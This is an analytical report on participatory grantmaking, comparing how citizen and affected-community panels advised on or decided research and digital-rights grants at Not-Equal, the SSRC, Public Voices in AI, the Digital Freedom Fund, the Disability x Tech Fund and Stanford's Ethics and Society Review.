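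Because every project had already passed peer review, citizens' lack of technical expertise could not lead them to fund unsound research. The letters also gave applicants far more room than Not-Equal's 300 words, and applicants knew from the outset that lay readers would rank them. But as with any lay panel that joins late, the citizens could choose only from projects that scientists had already selected.

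SSRC (2025) promised a panel of Americans "drawn from different walks of life" and different regions when it announced the fund. The nine people it recruited came from journalism, education, public service and business. None was an economist, but all had some professional contact with economics. The SSRC wanted people who could speak for the general public without an agenda, and it aimed for political balance, which made sense when public spending on science had become a partisan issue. It did not look for people with lived experience of the problems under study. A journalist who writes about rents, for example, is not an affected party for a project on housing in the way a tenant facing eviction is.

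The panel received eleven eligible applications. Each member rated some of them online, on criteria including benefit to society, creativity, the strength of the organisation and the team's qualifications. Members also wrote comments, and the SSRC replaced their names with random numbers before passing the ratings to the Sloan Foundation. The SSRC later reported that the foundation chose eight projects, on subjects from labour to housing. If all the grants stayed within the advertised range, they totalled between $200,000 and $2 million.

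Some of these criteria are poorly suited to a citizen panel. The NSF's reviewers had already assessed the research teams, and a teacher or journalist who had only a letter to read could add little to that assessment. A confident letter may also have raised the scores for creativity and team quality along with those for social benefit. Not-Equal's approach was better because it limited its panel to the one subject on which members had something to add.

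Not-Equal's panel members met, argued and supported each other, while the SSRC's structured ratings came from individuals whose names the foundation never saw. Anonymity makes it easier to be frank about a well-known professor's project, but discussion lets people discover considerations they would have missed alone. Johnson and Crivellaro thought that discussion changed some panellists' perspectives. Scientific reviewers and citizens did not assess proposals together in either scheme, so the citizens had little opportunity to change how those reviewers thought about social impact. They were more likely to change the thinking of applicants, who had to explain the value of their work to strangers.

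### What eleven applications can show

The SSRC concludes that the experiment "demonstrated promise", while admitting that the sample was small. The experiment showed that the procedure can work, since nine people who were not economists produced recommendations that a foundation could use, within a six-month programme. The SSRC also says that the winning projects reflected the panel's interest in research with clear social consequences. This claim is harder to accept, because every applicant had to write a letter about the social value of the work. The winners would show a preference only if they differed from the three losing projects, which the SSRC's report does not describe. The report also does not give the panel's ranking, so it is unclear whether the eight projects the foundation chose were the panel's top eight.

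Suppose the NSF's reviewers had also picked eight of the eleven projects. The two lists would share at least five, because each leaves out only three. Two groups choosing at random would differ by three projects, the maximum, about a third of the time (56 of the 165 possible choices), so even that much disagreement would not be evidence that citizens and scientists want different things. Complete agreement would be more informative, because it would happen by chance only once in 165 times.

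The SSRC could compare the citizens' full ranking of the projects with the scientists', which would give more information than a list of winners. It collected the NSF's scores and told applicants that it might study their NSF documents to evaluate the programme. But with eleven projects, the correlation would have to be above roughly 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, before chance became an unlikely explanation. All eleven had also done well enough to win NSF money, so the differences between their scientific scores may be small and partly accidental. And since each citizen read only some of the letters, one harsh reader could have moved a project several places.

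A larger funding round would allow a much better test. If a citizen panel had awarded the Alignment Project's 60 grants from its shortlist of 101, up to 41 of its choices could have differed from the experts'. The UK AI Security Institute could run that comparison on old applications without putting any grants at risk. It would need permission and a plain-language letter from each applicant. For the test to be fair, a second panel of experts would also have to rank the same proposals.

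## Public Voices in AI: a public panel advising on AI research grants

Public Voices in AI, a British research programme that ran from April 2024 to March 2025, gave members of the public a broader role but less formal power than Not-Equal or the SSRC did. Six people advised on the whole programme, including its surveys, its publications and a small grant fund. They did not score proposals or have a vote, so they had at most the second of the five degrees of power, commenting.

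UKRI put £850,000 into the programme, according to the University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI*. The university's Digital Good Network led it with four partners, including University College London (UCL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They were interested in harms that people already suffer, such as those in welfare systems, at borders and in policing. The programme is AI safety research only in the sense that it concerns these harms, and its grants paid for work with communities, not technical research.

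### The panel and the fund

Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, recruited the panel in June 2024. It chose six people of varied backgrounds who had already taken part in public engagement on AI, according to its *Public Voices in AI*. Some had served on its earlier People's Panel on AI, a group of randomly selected citizens who followed the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

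Five of the six panel members introduce themselves in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025). They are a retired librarian who now works in a café, a full-time carer, a housewife, a consultant wargamer and a technical manager at a water heating company. None mentions having been harmed by AI, so they were lay members but not obviously affected parties. Macaulay (2025), who organised the panel, recalls in *Weeknotes* that it held six two-hour meetings online and met in person for half a day at the end.

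People affected by AI were among the applicants. Lead applicants had to be charities, community groups or social enterprises with established links to people harmed or overlooked by AI, such as benefits claimants, migrants, disabled people and racial minorities. Action Together, which supports voluntary organisations, advertised a total of £170,000 for four to six projects, with up to £50,000 for each. The university had first announced up to £195,000.

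Projects had to go beyond "merely consulting" participants and help them bring about change, according to the listings site fundsforNGOs. The programme set a lower standard for its own panel, which Macaulay describes as a "sounding board". That role is close to the consultation that applicants had to go beyond.

Four organisations won grants: The People Speak, UNJUST, Migrants' Rights Network and the Workers' Observatory. If the programme kept to its budget, the grants averaged at most £42,500. Migrants' Rights Network's *AI Event in Parliament* describes workshops and interviews with people seeking asylum in London and the south of England, which led to a guide for migrants and the services that support them.

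The Workers' Observatory brought together about twenty food delivery riders in Edinburgh. In *Observations on Gig Worker Organising*, Villares explains what they knew about the software that sets their pay. The riders say an app first offers a delivery at or below the lowest fee it expects anyone to accept, then raises the fee until someone takes it. Riders have less than a minute to decide, and they fear that accepting a low fee will bring even lower offers later, a fear few computer scientists would have known to ask about. The riders also wrote and circulated their own survey of working conditions and set up a collective that outlasted the grant.

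### What the panel could have changed

Tim Davies, who led the panel project for Connected by Data, later told a conference of funders that the members' input had shaped "grantmaking calls and decisions". *AI Funders Conference* (Davies) gives no example. The claim about calls is hard to accept because the panel first met in the second week of July, after the call had closed (Davies, 2024, *Weeknotes*).

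| 2024 | The fund | The panel |
|---|---|---|
| June | Applications open | Connected by Data recruits members |
| 3 July | Applications close | |
| 9 July | | First meeting: introductions, and which uses of AI to cover in a survey |
| End of July | Applicants due to hear the results | |
| August | Migrants' Rights Network receives funding | Second meeting: the projects from the open call |
| 1 September | Earliest start for projects | |

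The panel cannot have shaped the published call at its meetings. The organisers already knew some members and might have consulted them earlier, but do not say that they did.

It is more plausible that members influenced the decisions. According to the official timetable, the programme chose its projects before the August meeting, but the choice may have slipped by a few weeks, in which case members could have commented on a shortlist. Connected by Data summarises the meeting as a discussion of communities "covered and missed in proposed qualitative research". That description fits a shortlist, but it also fits a final list of chosen projects.

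Connected by Data does not name the communities that the panel thought were missing. The members' article suggests they wanted to hear from older people who fear losing human contact when services adopt AI, South Asian communities with their own reasons to trust or distrust AI in healthcare, and people outside London and the south-east. The call listed a dozen or so groups as examples, but not older people. Pointing this out in May could have changed who applied. By August it was too late for that, though the panel could still have persuaded the programme to cover older people in its other research.

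The project's researchers make a smaller claim for the panel. In UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public*, a proposal for a conference session, they credit members with guiding the research and how it was published, especially in an online comic about AI, and with advising on guides for researchers, developers and policymakers. They do not mention grants among these contributions. Villares mentions the programme's support for the riders' project but not the panel. Nobody outside the project seems to have confirmed that the panel's advice won or lost anyone a grant.

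Davies also says that the panel shaped the design of surveys. The dates support this for the programme's survey of the public, which started in late October, after members had discussed possible uses of AI in July. That discussion came too late to shape the survey of AI researchers, which UCL had opened on 20 June.

### Why the panel was hard to run

Anna Beckett, who facilitated the meetings, believes that the panel improved the programme, but she also describes difficulties in *Getting the best from a public advisory panel* (Beckett, 2025). One was that members had to advise on what researchers should ask other people about AI, when most newcomers expect to give their own opinions. Macaulay thinks the organisers should have spent time at the start explaining how research projects work and what the panel would advise on.

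Timing caused more trouble. Members felt they could have contributed more if they had helped design the separate strands of the programme, which already existed when they arrived. But a panel that meets before there is a draft has nothing definite to criticise. The organisers also wanted to send papers a week before each meeting, but often could not because the researchers had not finished the material or made the decisions it depended on.

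Some questions also did not suit the panel. Beckett's example is asking members how to engage the public, which is a question for social researchers. Members were better at saying where to find people like themselves, what would make an invitation attractive and whom a sampling plan had left out. A funder of AI research could likewise ask lay advisers which people a list of projects leaves out.

As an experiment, Beckett used AI to write up a session from an automatic transcript. The write-up appeared to contain invented material and drifted from the words members had used. AI transcription and summaries have improved since, but the risk still matters more for members who advise than for members who vote, whose votes count even if the minutes are bad. Advice reaches the people who choose the grants mainly through the written record. Beckett recommends keeping a "you said, we did" list, and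 publishing one for the grants would show whether Davies is right.

The panel also needed a lot of support. Macaulay posted printed papers to members who wanted them, exchanged texts with someone nervous about travelling to London, and every few months spent 90 minutes on the phone with one member who wanted to talk through what they were learning. Some people still dropped out after the initial briefing. A fund the size of the Alignment Project could provide this support, but someone would need to have the time for it.

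### Experienced members or newcomers

Beckett defends recruiting people who had discussed AI before. They had their own views and the confidence to express them, and they could bring in the opinions of relatives, colleagues and customers.

Members' knowledge of debates on AI probably helped them less than it might seem, because the unfamiliar part of the job was research, and they needed time to settle in anyway. Newcomers can also work quickly. The earlier People's Panel had 11 members, many of whom had never discussed AI, and it produced seven recommendations after three days. Those members had expert facilitators and long sessions together, so the two panels are not directly comparable, but a funder can apparently get much of the benefit of experience by preparing people well.

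Recruiting people with experience narrowed the choice of members. A specialist organisation had drawn a representative sample of people in England for the People's Panel, whereas the organisers of the new panel wrote to past participants and asked partner organisations to do the same. All the members came from England or Northern Ireland, and none were under 25. People who volunteer to discuss AI a second time are also likely to be more interested in it than other people and more convinced that such discussions are worthwhile, so it is unsurprising that their joint article calls for more public engagement.

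Still, six people cannot represent a country, however a funder selects them. It matters more whether they know something the researchers do not, and for this fund, having attended events about AI was a weak test of that. A delivery rider or someone denied a benefit by an automated system would have known more about what the projects were for, though an organiser would have had to check that they had no connection with an applicant.

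### Where researchers and the public differ

The programme's two large surveys give some idea of which priorities a lay vote might change. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that UCL collected from 4,260 AI researchers worldwide in summer 2024. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the United Kingdom in autumn 2024.

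The two sets of answers can't be combined into a single ranking because the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about eight particular uses of AI, such as driverless cars and welfare assessments, while UCL asked researchers about AI in general. To compare harms directly, O'Donovan and colleagues instead used a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public.

That comparison shows more agreement than they had expected. Researchers and the public chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Among researchers, the shares were 77, 65 and 59 per cent respectively, according to the technology news outlet Tech Brew (2025). The lists differ at fourth place, where researchers put a loss of social contact (47 per cent) and the public put worse customer service. For a claimant whose payments have been stopped by mistake,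 worse customer service may mean losing the chance to reach a person who can correct it.

Researchers and the public differ much more on benefits. About 87 per cent of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1 per cent of researchers, did not believe that AI could have a positive effect on people's lives. Lay members might therefore be harder than scientists to persuade when a proposal relies on AI's expected benefits, even if both groups worry about the same harms.

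They might also give more weight to explanation. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 62 per cent wanted an explanation to accompany every automated decision, and only 8 per cent thought accuracy mattered more. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers were less concerned about explanations than the British public had been in an earlier round of the same survey. This matters for technical AI safety, where many projects try to work out why a model behaves as it does. But an account of a model's internal calculations may not help someone who wants to know why their claim failed, so a lay panel might not favour the project that a specialist would expect it to.

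About half of both academic researchers and the British public said companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train on text or images, excluding those who answered "don't know". With those answers included, the shares were 47 per cent of researchers and 37 per cent of the public. A quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 per cent of researchers.

Neither survey is much help with catastrophic risk. When UCL asked researchers to name their greatest worry, only 3.4 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6 per cent for malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a reason to correct the priorities of AI safety. But they counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 per cent, and more research on people's greatest worries would not necessarily do the most good. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about eight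 uses of AI, none of which involved losing control of an advanced system, so its results do not show how the public would rank that danger.

### From a survey to a vote

A survey is weak evidence of how a panel would decide, even on present harms, because respondents pick harms from a list while panel members choose between proposals. Someone who considers disinformation the worst problem might still reject a vague project about it and fund a good one on fraud.

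Discussion also changes opinions. Over their year together, some members of the People's Advisory Panel became more optimistic about AI and others more worried, so even their own answers at the start would have poorly predicted their views at the end.

Of the 99,516 researchers UCL invited, 7.6 per cent started its survey and about 5 per cent finished, and those who completed it may care more than most researchers about social questions. The researchers lived all over the world and the public sample was British, though O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between researchers in Britain and the rest. All these answers are at least two years old, and AI has changed enough since 2024 to have altered what people fear.

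National averages hide the views of the people a funder may most want to hear from. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 39 per cent of the public were concerned about police use of facial recognition, but 57 per cent of Black respondents were. A majority of a six-person panel would share that concern about one time in six if the funder picked members at random from the general public, and almost half the time if it picked them at random from the Black population. The panel's majority view would therefore depend heavily on whom the funder recruited and, with only six members, also on luck.

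The UCL survey is better evidence of how researchers would react to a lay vote. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning late in the process. They also tend to attribute public unease about AI to a lack of knowledge. Choosing which research to fund is about as early as the public can be involved, so a funder that gave lay members a vote would have to persuade the scientists on the panel to accept it, as well as prepare the lay members.

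## Grants on digital harms decided by the communities concerned

The Digital Freedom Fund, a charity in Amsterdam, pays for lawsuits over digital rights in Europe. Since late 2025, a group from outside the organisation has chosen every new project it supports. The fund had no scientists to persuade when it made this change. Many of the cases concern technology that already harms people, such as facial recognition or software that helps decide who gets benefits. The fund does not deal with catastrophic risk or technical research on AI, so its work overlaps with AI safety research only where that research covers present harms.

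Before the change, about four-fifths of the money went to lawsuits and the rest to research to prepare for them. Xnet, for example, used a grant to document the sale of Spanish freelancers' personal data. A court relied on Xnet's report when ordering the Chamber of Commerce to delete the data, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The fund began its experiment with these research grants, which are the part of the programme most like the work of a research funder.

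### From staff to a group of ten

Under the Digital Freedom Fund's old system, two outside experts assessed each application but had no part in the decision, which the fund's staff made (Digital Freedom Fund, *Panel of Experts*). The reform therefore mainly took power from the staff. Thomas Vink, who leads the fund's grantmaking, argued in *Transforming our grantmaking through participatory decision-making* (October 2024) that participatory grantmaking would let people with lived experience of digital rights violations decide who gets the money.

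About 40 people applied to join the new Community Peer Group. The fund chose ten and paid them all for their time, whereas the experts had done their first two assessments each year without pay. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the group reviewed 22 research applications and funded three.

*Community-led decision making* (Ćurčić, Domínguez de Olazábal and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked. One member read four applications and another read five. If that was typical, each application had about two readers, the same as before. The difference was that the members then discussed the applications together and tried to reach a consensus, with extra time for the disputed ones. Olivia Njoroge, one of the ten members, valued the background that others could supply about particular applications.

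One of the three grants went to Civil Rights Defenders, which is preparing to challenge a Swedish law that makes public bodies report people they suspect of lacking valid papers. Another went to two organisations investigating Spanish companies' part in the surveillance of Palestinians. The third went to ACCEPT, a Romanian association working on discrimination against LGBT people in digital identity systems.

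Foundations lose credibility if they let outsiders decide on only small amounts of money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Who Decides*. The Digital Freedom Fund avoided this by quickly expanding the group to 17 people for the next round and letting them decide on lawsuits as well as research. *One year of community-led grant decision making* (Avramov, Luong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board made the arrangement permanent in March 2026.

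This is close to deciding alone, the highest of the five degrees of power. But the board still has formal authority over everything the organisation does, and staff selected the first members and run the meetings. The fund says it has not yet worked out how the group might help to set the strategy and criteria. For now, members have more power over individual grants than Not-Equal's panel had, but less over the criteria for judging them.

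### Did different projects win?

Vink publishes the results of each round, which makes a rough comparison possible. Vink's *Winter 2025 update on new grants* (2025) gives the figures for November 2024, the last round that staff decided entirely. The figures for later rounds come from Vink's *Summer 2025 update on new grants* (2025), *Winter 2025/2026 update on new grants* (2025) and *DFF funds 16 new legal actions for digital rights* (2026).

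| Round | Who decided | Research applications funded | Lawsuit applications funded | Grants or grantees new to the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Staff | 3 of 21 | 7 of 29 | 6 of 10 |
| June 2025 | Peer Group on research, staff on lawsuits | 3 of 24 | 8 of 35 | 7 of 11 |
| November 2025 | Peer Group | 5 of 41 | 8 of 32 | 8 of 13 |
| June 2026 | Peer Group | 9 (total not given) | 7 (total not given) | 13 of 17 |

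(Vink counts 24 research applications in June 2025, two more than the members do.)

The group's choices look much like the staff's. Staff funded 14 per cent of research applications in November 2024, and the group funded 12 or 13 per cent in each of its first two rounds. Staff funded 24 per cent of applications for lawsuits, and the group funded 25 per cent. Research made up more than half of the grants in June 2026, but perhaps only because more people applied for research grants.

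Newcomers did not clearly gain either. Between 2021 and 2024, when staff decided, 52 of 77 grantees (68 per cent) were new to the fund, compared with 21 of 30 (70 per cent) in the two rounds that the group decided entirely. Di Luong, a member of the group, nevertheless thinks its wider range of experience helped several organisations win their first grant.

The subjects of the grants changed a little more. The fund calls 2025 its biggest year yet for LGBTI projects. Six are recognisable from the published descriptions, and the group chose five of them. Staff funded three in all of 2024. But only two of the 16 grants in June 2026 were recognisably for LGBTI projects, so the 2025 increase may have been chance.

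The June 2026 round also included the fund's first two projects on environmental justice, both against data centres. The group approved them, but staff had probably encouraged such applications. In September 2025 they held a workshop in Marseille on the environmental harm caused by data centres and on ways to challenge AI infrastructure in court.

The clearest difference is the size of the grants. The average grant was about €34,000 in May 2024, based on figures in Vink's *Summer 2024 update on new grants* (2024), and almost €40,000 that November. Under the group, the average was about €28,000 and then €31,000. Research grants are smaller than lawsuit grants, but that explains only part of the drop. The group may have preferred to share the money more widely, or it may have been responding to the rise in applications, from 50 to 86 a round in under two years.

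The group may have changed which applications were funded, even though the results were similar. Both sets of judges had far more good applications than money, so most of the hard choices were among strong applications. In 2025, reviewers rated 85 of 132 applications positively, and the fund supported 24 (the annual report also gives 26).

*A Test of Rubric Scoring Versus Popular Voting Selection* (Wojcik, Ford and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2013 study by Johnson that also found little difference between the choices of community boards and traditional foundation boards. The community boards favoured slightly smaller organisations, but both preferred older and more financially efficient applicants. People who cannot easily check a charity's quality seem to rely on the same signs of it, whatever their background.

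The Digital Freedom Fund would have had a better test if the previous experts and staff had separately judged the pilot's 22 applications, but it can still follow the pilot's projects. Four of the ten grants in November 2024 paid for lawsuits that grew out of research the fund had supported earlier. In a few years, the fund should be able to see whether the research the group chose leads to lawsuits as often, although a lawsuit is not the only useful result.

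### Affected people or colleagues?

The Digital Freedom Fund's *Community Peer Group* lists 21 current and former members, eight of whom work in law or litigation. Others are campaigners, non-profit managers and academics, including a lecturer at Cambridge and a researcher in Amsterdam. Several work for organisations that represent people exposed to digital harm, such as sex workers and people living with HIV, and one member is a Roma feminist who directs a library. A few more may have experienced these harms without mentioning it in their short professional biographies.

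Many of these members count as affected parties, at least as representatives. But few obviously resemble the wrongly accused benefits claimant, and the fund's recruitment made it unlikely that someone like her would join. The fund asked candidates for a CV and a paragraph about their motives, and it advertised to a network of mostly organisations. Not requiring litigation experience widened the pool, but mostly to professionals in neighbouring fields.

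In the Peer Group, lawyers and campaigners judged other lawyers' and campaigners' plans, which is a form of peer review. The results are therefore better evidence on replacing staff with people who work in the field than on giving a vote to people whom technology has harmed.

Atanas Avramov, who works for the HIV association, says the group checked whether each application involved the people targeted by the practice being challenged, and whether it would protect them. Protection matters in litigation because a claimant may have to reveal an illness or immigration status in court. Any funder could add these checks to its criteria, with or without affected people on the panel.

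### When the judges may also be applicants

Some members of the Peer Group work for organisations the fund has supported. Danilo Ćurčić works for A 11, a Serbian organisation that won a grant in November 2023 to study a law under which software helps decide who gets social benefits. Avramov's association won a grant in the same round, according to Vink's *Winter 2024 update on new grants* (2024). Both grants came before the Peer Group existed, so neither man could have influenced them as a member.

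ACCEPT is harder to assess from outside. It won grants in both 2025 rounds, which the Peer Group decided. One of its lawyers is on the group's list of members, but the list doesn't give joining dates, so readers can't tell whether there was a conflict of interest to manage. She may well have joined afterwards, since six people joined in 2026. Every member signs a conflict of interest policy, and nothing suggests that anyone acted improperly. Publishing joining dates and a record of who left which discussion would settle the matter.

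Having a panel member leave the room while her own organisation's application is discussed may not be enough to prevent bias. When 13 of 73 applications win, she can help her organisation by marking down its rivals. Under the *Conflicts of interest policy* of Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, a committee member with close ties to an applicant misses the discussion of that application, but one who has applied in the same round misses the whole meeting and sees none of its papers. More than 300 organisations have applied to the Digital Freedom Fund since 2018, so a rule this strict might exclude many of the people who know the field best.

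Some schemes openly accept that the people awarding the grants have a conflict of interest. The Paul Ramsay Foundation in Australia gave ten organisations A$1 million and had them decide together how to divide it. *Building the Evidence* (Ang, Abdo and colleagues, 2023), a review of participatory grantmaking, uses that scheme as its main case. It concludes that the method moves bias from funders to grantees without removing it, and that existing research neither supports nor disproves the claim that the method works better than other ways of giving.

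A member's loyalty to a cause is harder to regulate than a tie to an employer. In November 2025 the group funded a Berlin collective that is preparing a case about platforms that remove sex workers' accounts. A member who campaigns for sex workers' rights would probably favour such a project. A year earlier, staff had themselves funded research on websites used by sex workers, so this grant is no sign of favouritism. A funder that wants panel members who have experienced a harm has to accept that they will have some sympathy for work against it, but it should be much stricter about their financial ties.

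### Workload, gaps and the people who were turned down

Applications grew faster than the group, so if each again had two readers, members in the second round read seven to nine each, about twice as many as in the first. Jędrzej Niklas, the Cambridge lecturer, found the process slower than writing an individual expert review and thought that meeting on Zoom weakened the discussion. Others wanted to meet in person or have a longer funding cycle. The fund added members, although larger groups take longer to agree. It also set aside time for members to get to know each other, but a few withdrew after the round that closed in February 2026.

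Some members wanted to back small, local organisations, and others preferred projects with a clear route to wider change. Niklas did not think either side was wrong. Members weighed these aims against each other in discussion, and sometimes returned to an application with low initial ratings that a panel might have dropped if it had simply averaged its marks.

The group also had gaps in expertise. Paige Collings, a lawyer in the first group, suggested checking whether members covered all the regions and subjects that the fund supports, and the fund recruited more people when it added lawsuits to the group's work. Yet none of the members it lists is based in Turkey, where eight of the 86 applications in 2026 came from. Luong would also like shared guidance on projects in repressive countries. These projects often need more money to keep people safe, so they can look expensive beside similar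 ones in Germany.

The evaluation is the weakest part of the pilot. Members filled in a survey after the first round, and there was a second evaluation in November. They overwhelmingly thought the process was working and wanted to stay involved. That is useful to know, because a scheme its members disliked would not last. But the members had just received new powers and were paid for using them, so they were unlikely to recommend giving them up.

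One member, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, wanted to know how the process had felt to applicants who were not selected, and another, Shradha, suggested letting them observe decision meetings. The fund's later account of the first year again consists of members answering Vink's questions. More than 100 applications failed in 2025, and those applicants could say whether the reasons they received made sense and whether the group had understood their case. Those who had also applied under the old system could compare the two.

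### Disabled advisers and the Disability x Tech Fund

The Disability x Tech Fund, an American fund that supports technology work by groups led by disabled people, moved in the opposite direction. Its advisers used to help choose the grants and now make recommendations. Borealis Philanthropy, which distributes money for larger donors, runs the fund, and the Ford Foundation approved $1.12 million for it in November 2021.

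The fund addresses harms close to the social side of AI safety. During the pandemic, schools used eye-tracking software to catch students cheating in online exams, and it flagged some students with movement disorders because their bodies moved differently. Albert Fox Cahn, whose organisation was among the first grantees, gives this example in Inside Philanthropy's *For This New Fund, “There Is No Technology Justice Without Disability Justice”*. People in more than a dozen American states were fighting cuts to their home care that followed the introduction of algorithms to set care levels, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ford Foundation Creates First-of-Its-Kind Fund to Tackle Disability Bias in Technology* (2023).

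Everyone on the 2022 advisory committee was disabled, and many also knew the technology industry or its politics. Borealis Philanthropy's *Digging Deeper* introduces four of them: a specialist in plain language, a technology policy fellow, a computer science fellow at Mozilla and a technical manager at the streaming company Twitch. A funder of AI research could also look for people who are both affected and expert, although they may be less typical of those who lose care hours because of an algorithm.

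The committee added a plain-language version and a long list of example projects to the call for proposals, to help people see that their own ideas might qualify. By 2024, applicants could also answer by phone or video.

Accounts of who chose the first grantees differ slightly. The Ford Foundation (2023) states that the committee "nominated and selected" them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that disabled advisers and Borealis chose them together. Liz Henry, the programme manager, wrote in an email to other software developers that "we" had selected them, after mentioning both the programme team and the committee. The two groups most likely decided together. Henry is also disabled and had served on the committee, so the staff and the people affected overlapped.

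The rules for 2024 were clearer and gave the committee less power. Borealis Philanthropy (2024) said that its own team would select all grantees, with support and recommendations from the committee. This gave the committee the second degree of power, commenting. In the larger Disability Inclusion Fund, which includes the technology fund, a committee with a majority of disability advocates selects the grantees alongside invited funders, according to the Disability Inclusion Fund (2025).

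In its call, Borealis does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the 2024 committee included some grantees from the first round, and having staff decide offers some protection against conflicts of interest. Borealis Philanthropy's *The Disability Inclusion Fund Moves Over $4.75 Million to Disabled-Led Organizations* lists the nine organisations that shared $700,000 from the technology fund that year, and none of the seven original grantees is among them. Two of the seven did receive money from the larger fund at the same time.

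Little of the money went to research. The first round made seven grants, five to organisations and two to fellows, and only one was clearly for a study. Rieko Shepherd, a fellow at Community Legal Services, was to analyse the automated tools that help decide who qualifies for benefits. The others paid for campaigning, litigation, accessible technology or work to make information easier to use. In the 2024 group, the Bazelon Center and the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund identify and fight algorithmic bias, which requires some research, and AImpower works on video calls for people with speech differences. The other six do work such as designing wheelchairs for small children or teaching science in sign language.

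The review questions suited that kind of work. Borealis asked reviewers what excited them about an application, which barriers it would remove and how it would strengthen the disability movement, but not whether a study's method could produce a reliable answer. Borealis Philanthropy's *Disability Inclusion Fund Grant Opportunity* (2026) lists "academic research projects" among the examples of work that it would probably not fund. Staff still make the selection with the committee's advice, so a university team that wanted disabled people to judge its study of a benefits algorithm would have to apply to another funder.

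## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: experts asking on behalf of those affected

In 2020, Stanford University introduced the Ethics and Society Review, which requires researchers who win certain internal grants for AI research to consider whom their project might harm before they receive the money. Academics read the researchers' answers and try to think of harms that affected people might raise. If the reviewers do this well, a funder has less need for lay members.

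Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) awards the grants. They fund AI research in general, including medical and educational tools, so few of the projects are AI safety research. Reviewers mostly consider present social harms, though an occasional case comes closer to catastrophic risk.

### A condition on the money

American universities have ethics committees, called institutional review boards, to protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. A team that builds an AI system without studying anyone directly may therefore never face an ethics review. According to Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein began thinking about this gap after the philosopher Debra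 Satz mentioned it in an email about a rejected grant application. They set up the Ethics and Society Review with the political scientist Margaret Levi and the medical ethicist David Magnus.

Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* sets out the steps:

1. Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal. They describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to other societies, and explain how they will reduce them.
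2. The funder judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statements. Over one or two weeks it may raise further risks, suggest remedies or name people the team should involve.
4. The researchers reply in writing and can commit to new measures.
5. The panel makes its recommendation, and the funder releases the money.

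Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024) says the form prompts researchers to ask whose interests the project represents, whose it leaves out and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions. By contrast, the social impact section of Not-Equal's application asked only about benefits.

Levi describes the review as "more of a collaborative than a compliance model", and the panel does not rank projects. It still has some power, because if no reasonable precaution would be enough, it tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. The team's 2024 letter does not give the number of projects that ended this way.

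The panel may now have more influence on which projects win. In the original design, the review began after the merit decision. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000, lists the review's recommendations among the selection criteria. If the panel's opinion affects who wins, applicants have more reason to prepare a careful statement, but also more reason to play down a risk they can't solve.

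### What the researchers reported

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year and, according to the university's student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, asked for further discussion of 16. In *Ethics and society review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) surveyed and interviewed researchers who had gone through the process. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, research plans that left out diverse stakeholders, unrepresentative data, and dual use (the possibility that someone could use a helpful technology to cause harm).

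In the survey, 58 per cent of researchers felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, with a wide margin of error from 37 to 77 per cent. All respondents were willing to submit future projects, with a margin from 87 to 100 per cent. These ranges are consistent with a sample of 26 people, of whom 15 reported an influence.

According to The Stanford Daily, 67 per cent of the researchers whom the panel had asked for further discussion reported an influence. Since the overall figure was 58 per cent, roughly half of those whose statements the panel approved without discussion must also have reported one. Writing the statement therefore probably accounted for much of the influence. A funder could require a similar statement at almost no cost, though researchers might take less care over it if they knew nobody would question it.

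All these figures are researchers' own reports from 2021, collected by the scheme's founders. "Influenced the design" could mean a new research question or one extra check on the data, and there was no comparison group of researchers who received grants without the review. The unanimous willingness to return is good evidence that the process was bearable, but not that projects became safer. Bernstein had expected researchers to complain about red tape.

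Some change is plausible, because computer scientists seem to do little of this thinking unprompted. For *That's important, but*, Do and Jiang (2023) interviewed 20 of them and found that they generally considered unintended consequences important but rarely examined them. The main obstacles were the lack of a formal process and an academic culture that rewards fast progress and publications. Stanford's review supplies a formal process and, by making funding conditional on it, gives busy researchers a reason to consider consequences, though it does little to change the culture.

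By November 2024 the scheme had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and $67 million in research money. The team also published the share of HAI projects in which each common risk came up:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening of existing inequities | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the tool or model | 34% |
| Exclusion of affected communities | 26% |
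| Mistakes by users | 23% |

The team classifies both the proposals and the panel's comments, but the published shares do not separate the risks researchers identified themselves from those the panel added. Separating them would show what the panel contributes, and the team already has the documents to do this. Stanford HAI also suggests that the process may have a lasting effect on how researchers approach their work, but it gives no measurement of that effect.

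### Spreading the idea

In 2021, Levi hoped to take the process to other universities and to companies. The Stanford Daily later reported that the process had grown within the university, where researchers outside the grant programme had asked for reviews, the organisers had begun to expand into other areas of engineering, and students on a design course were doing a mock version.

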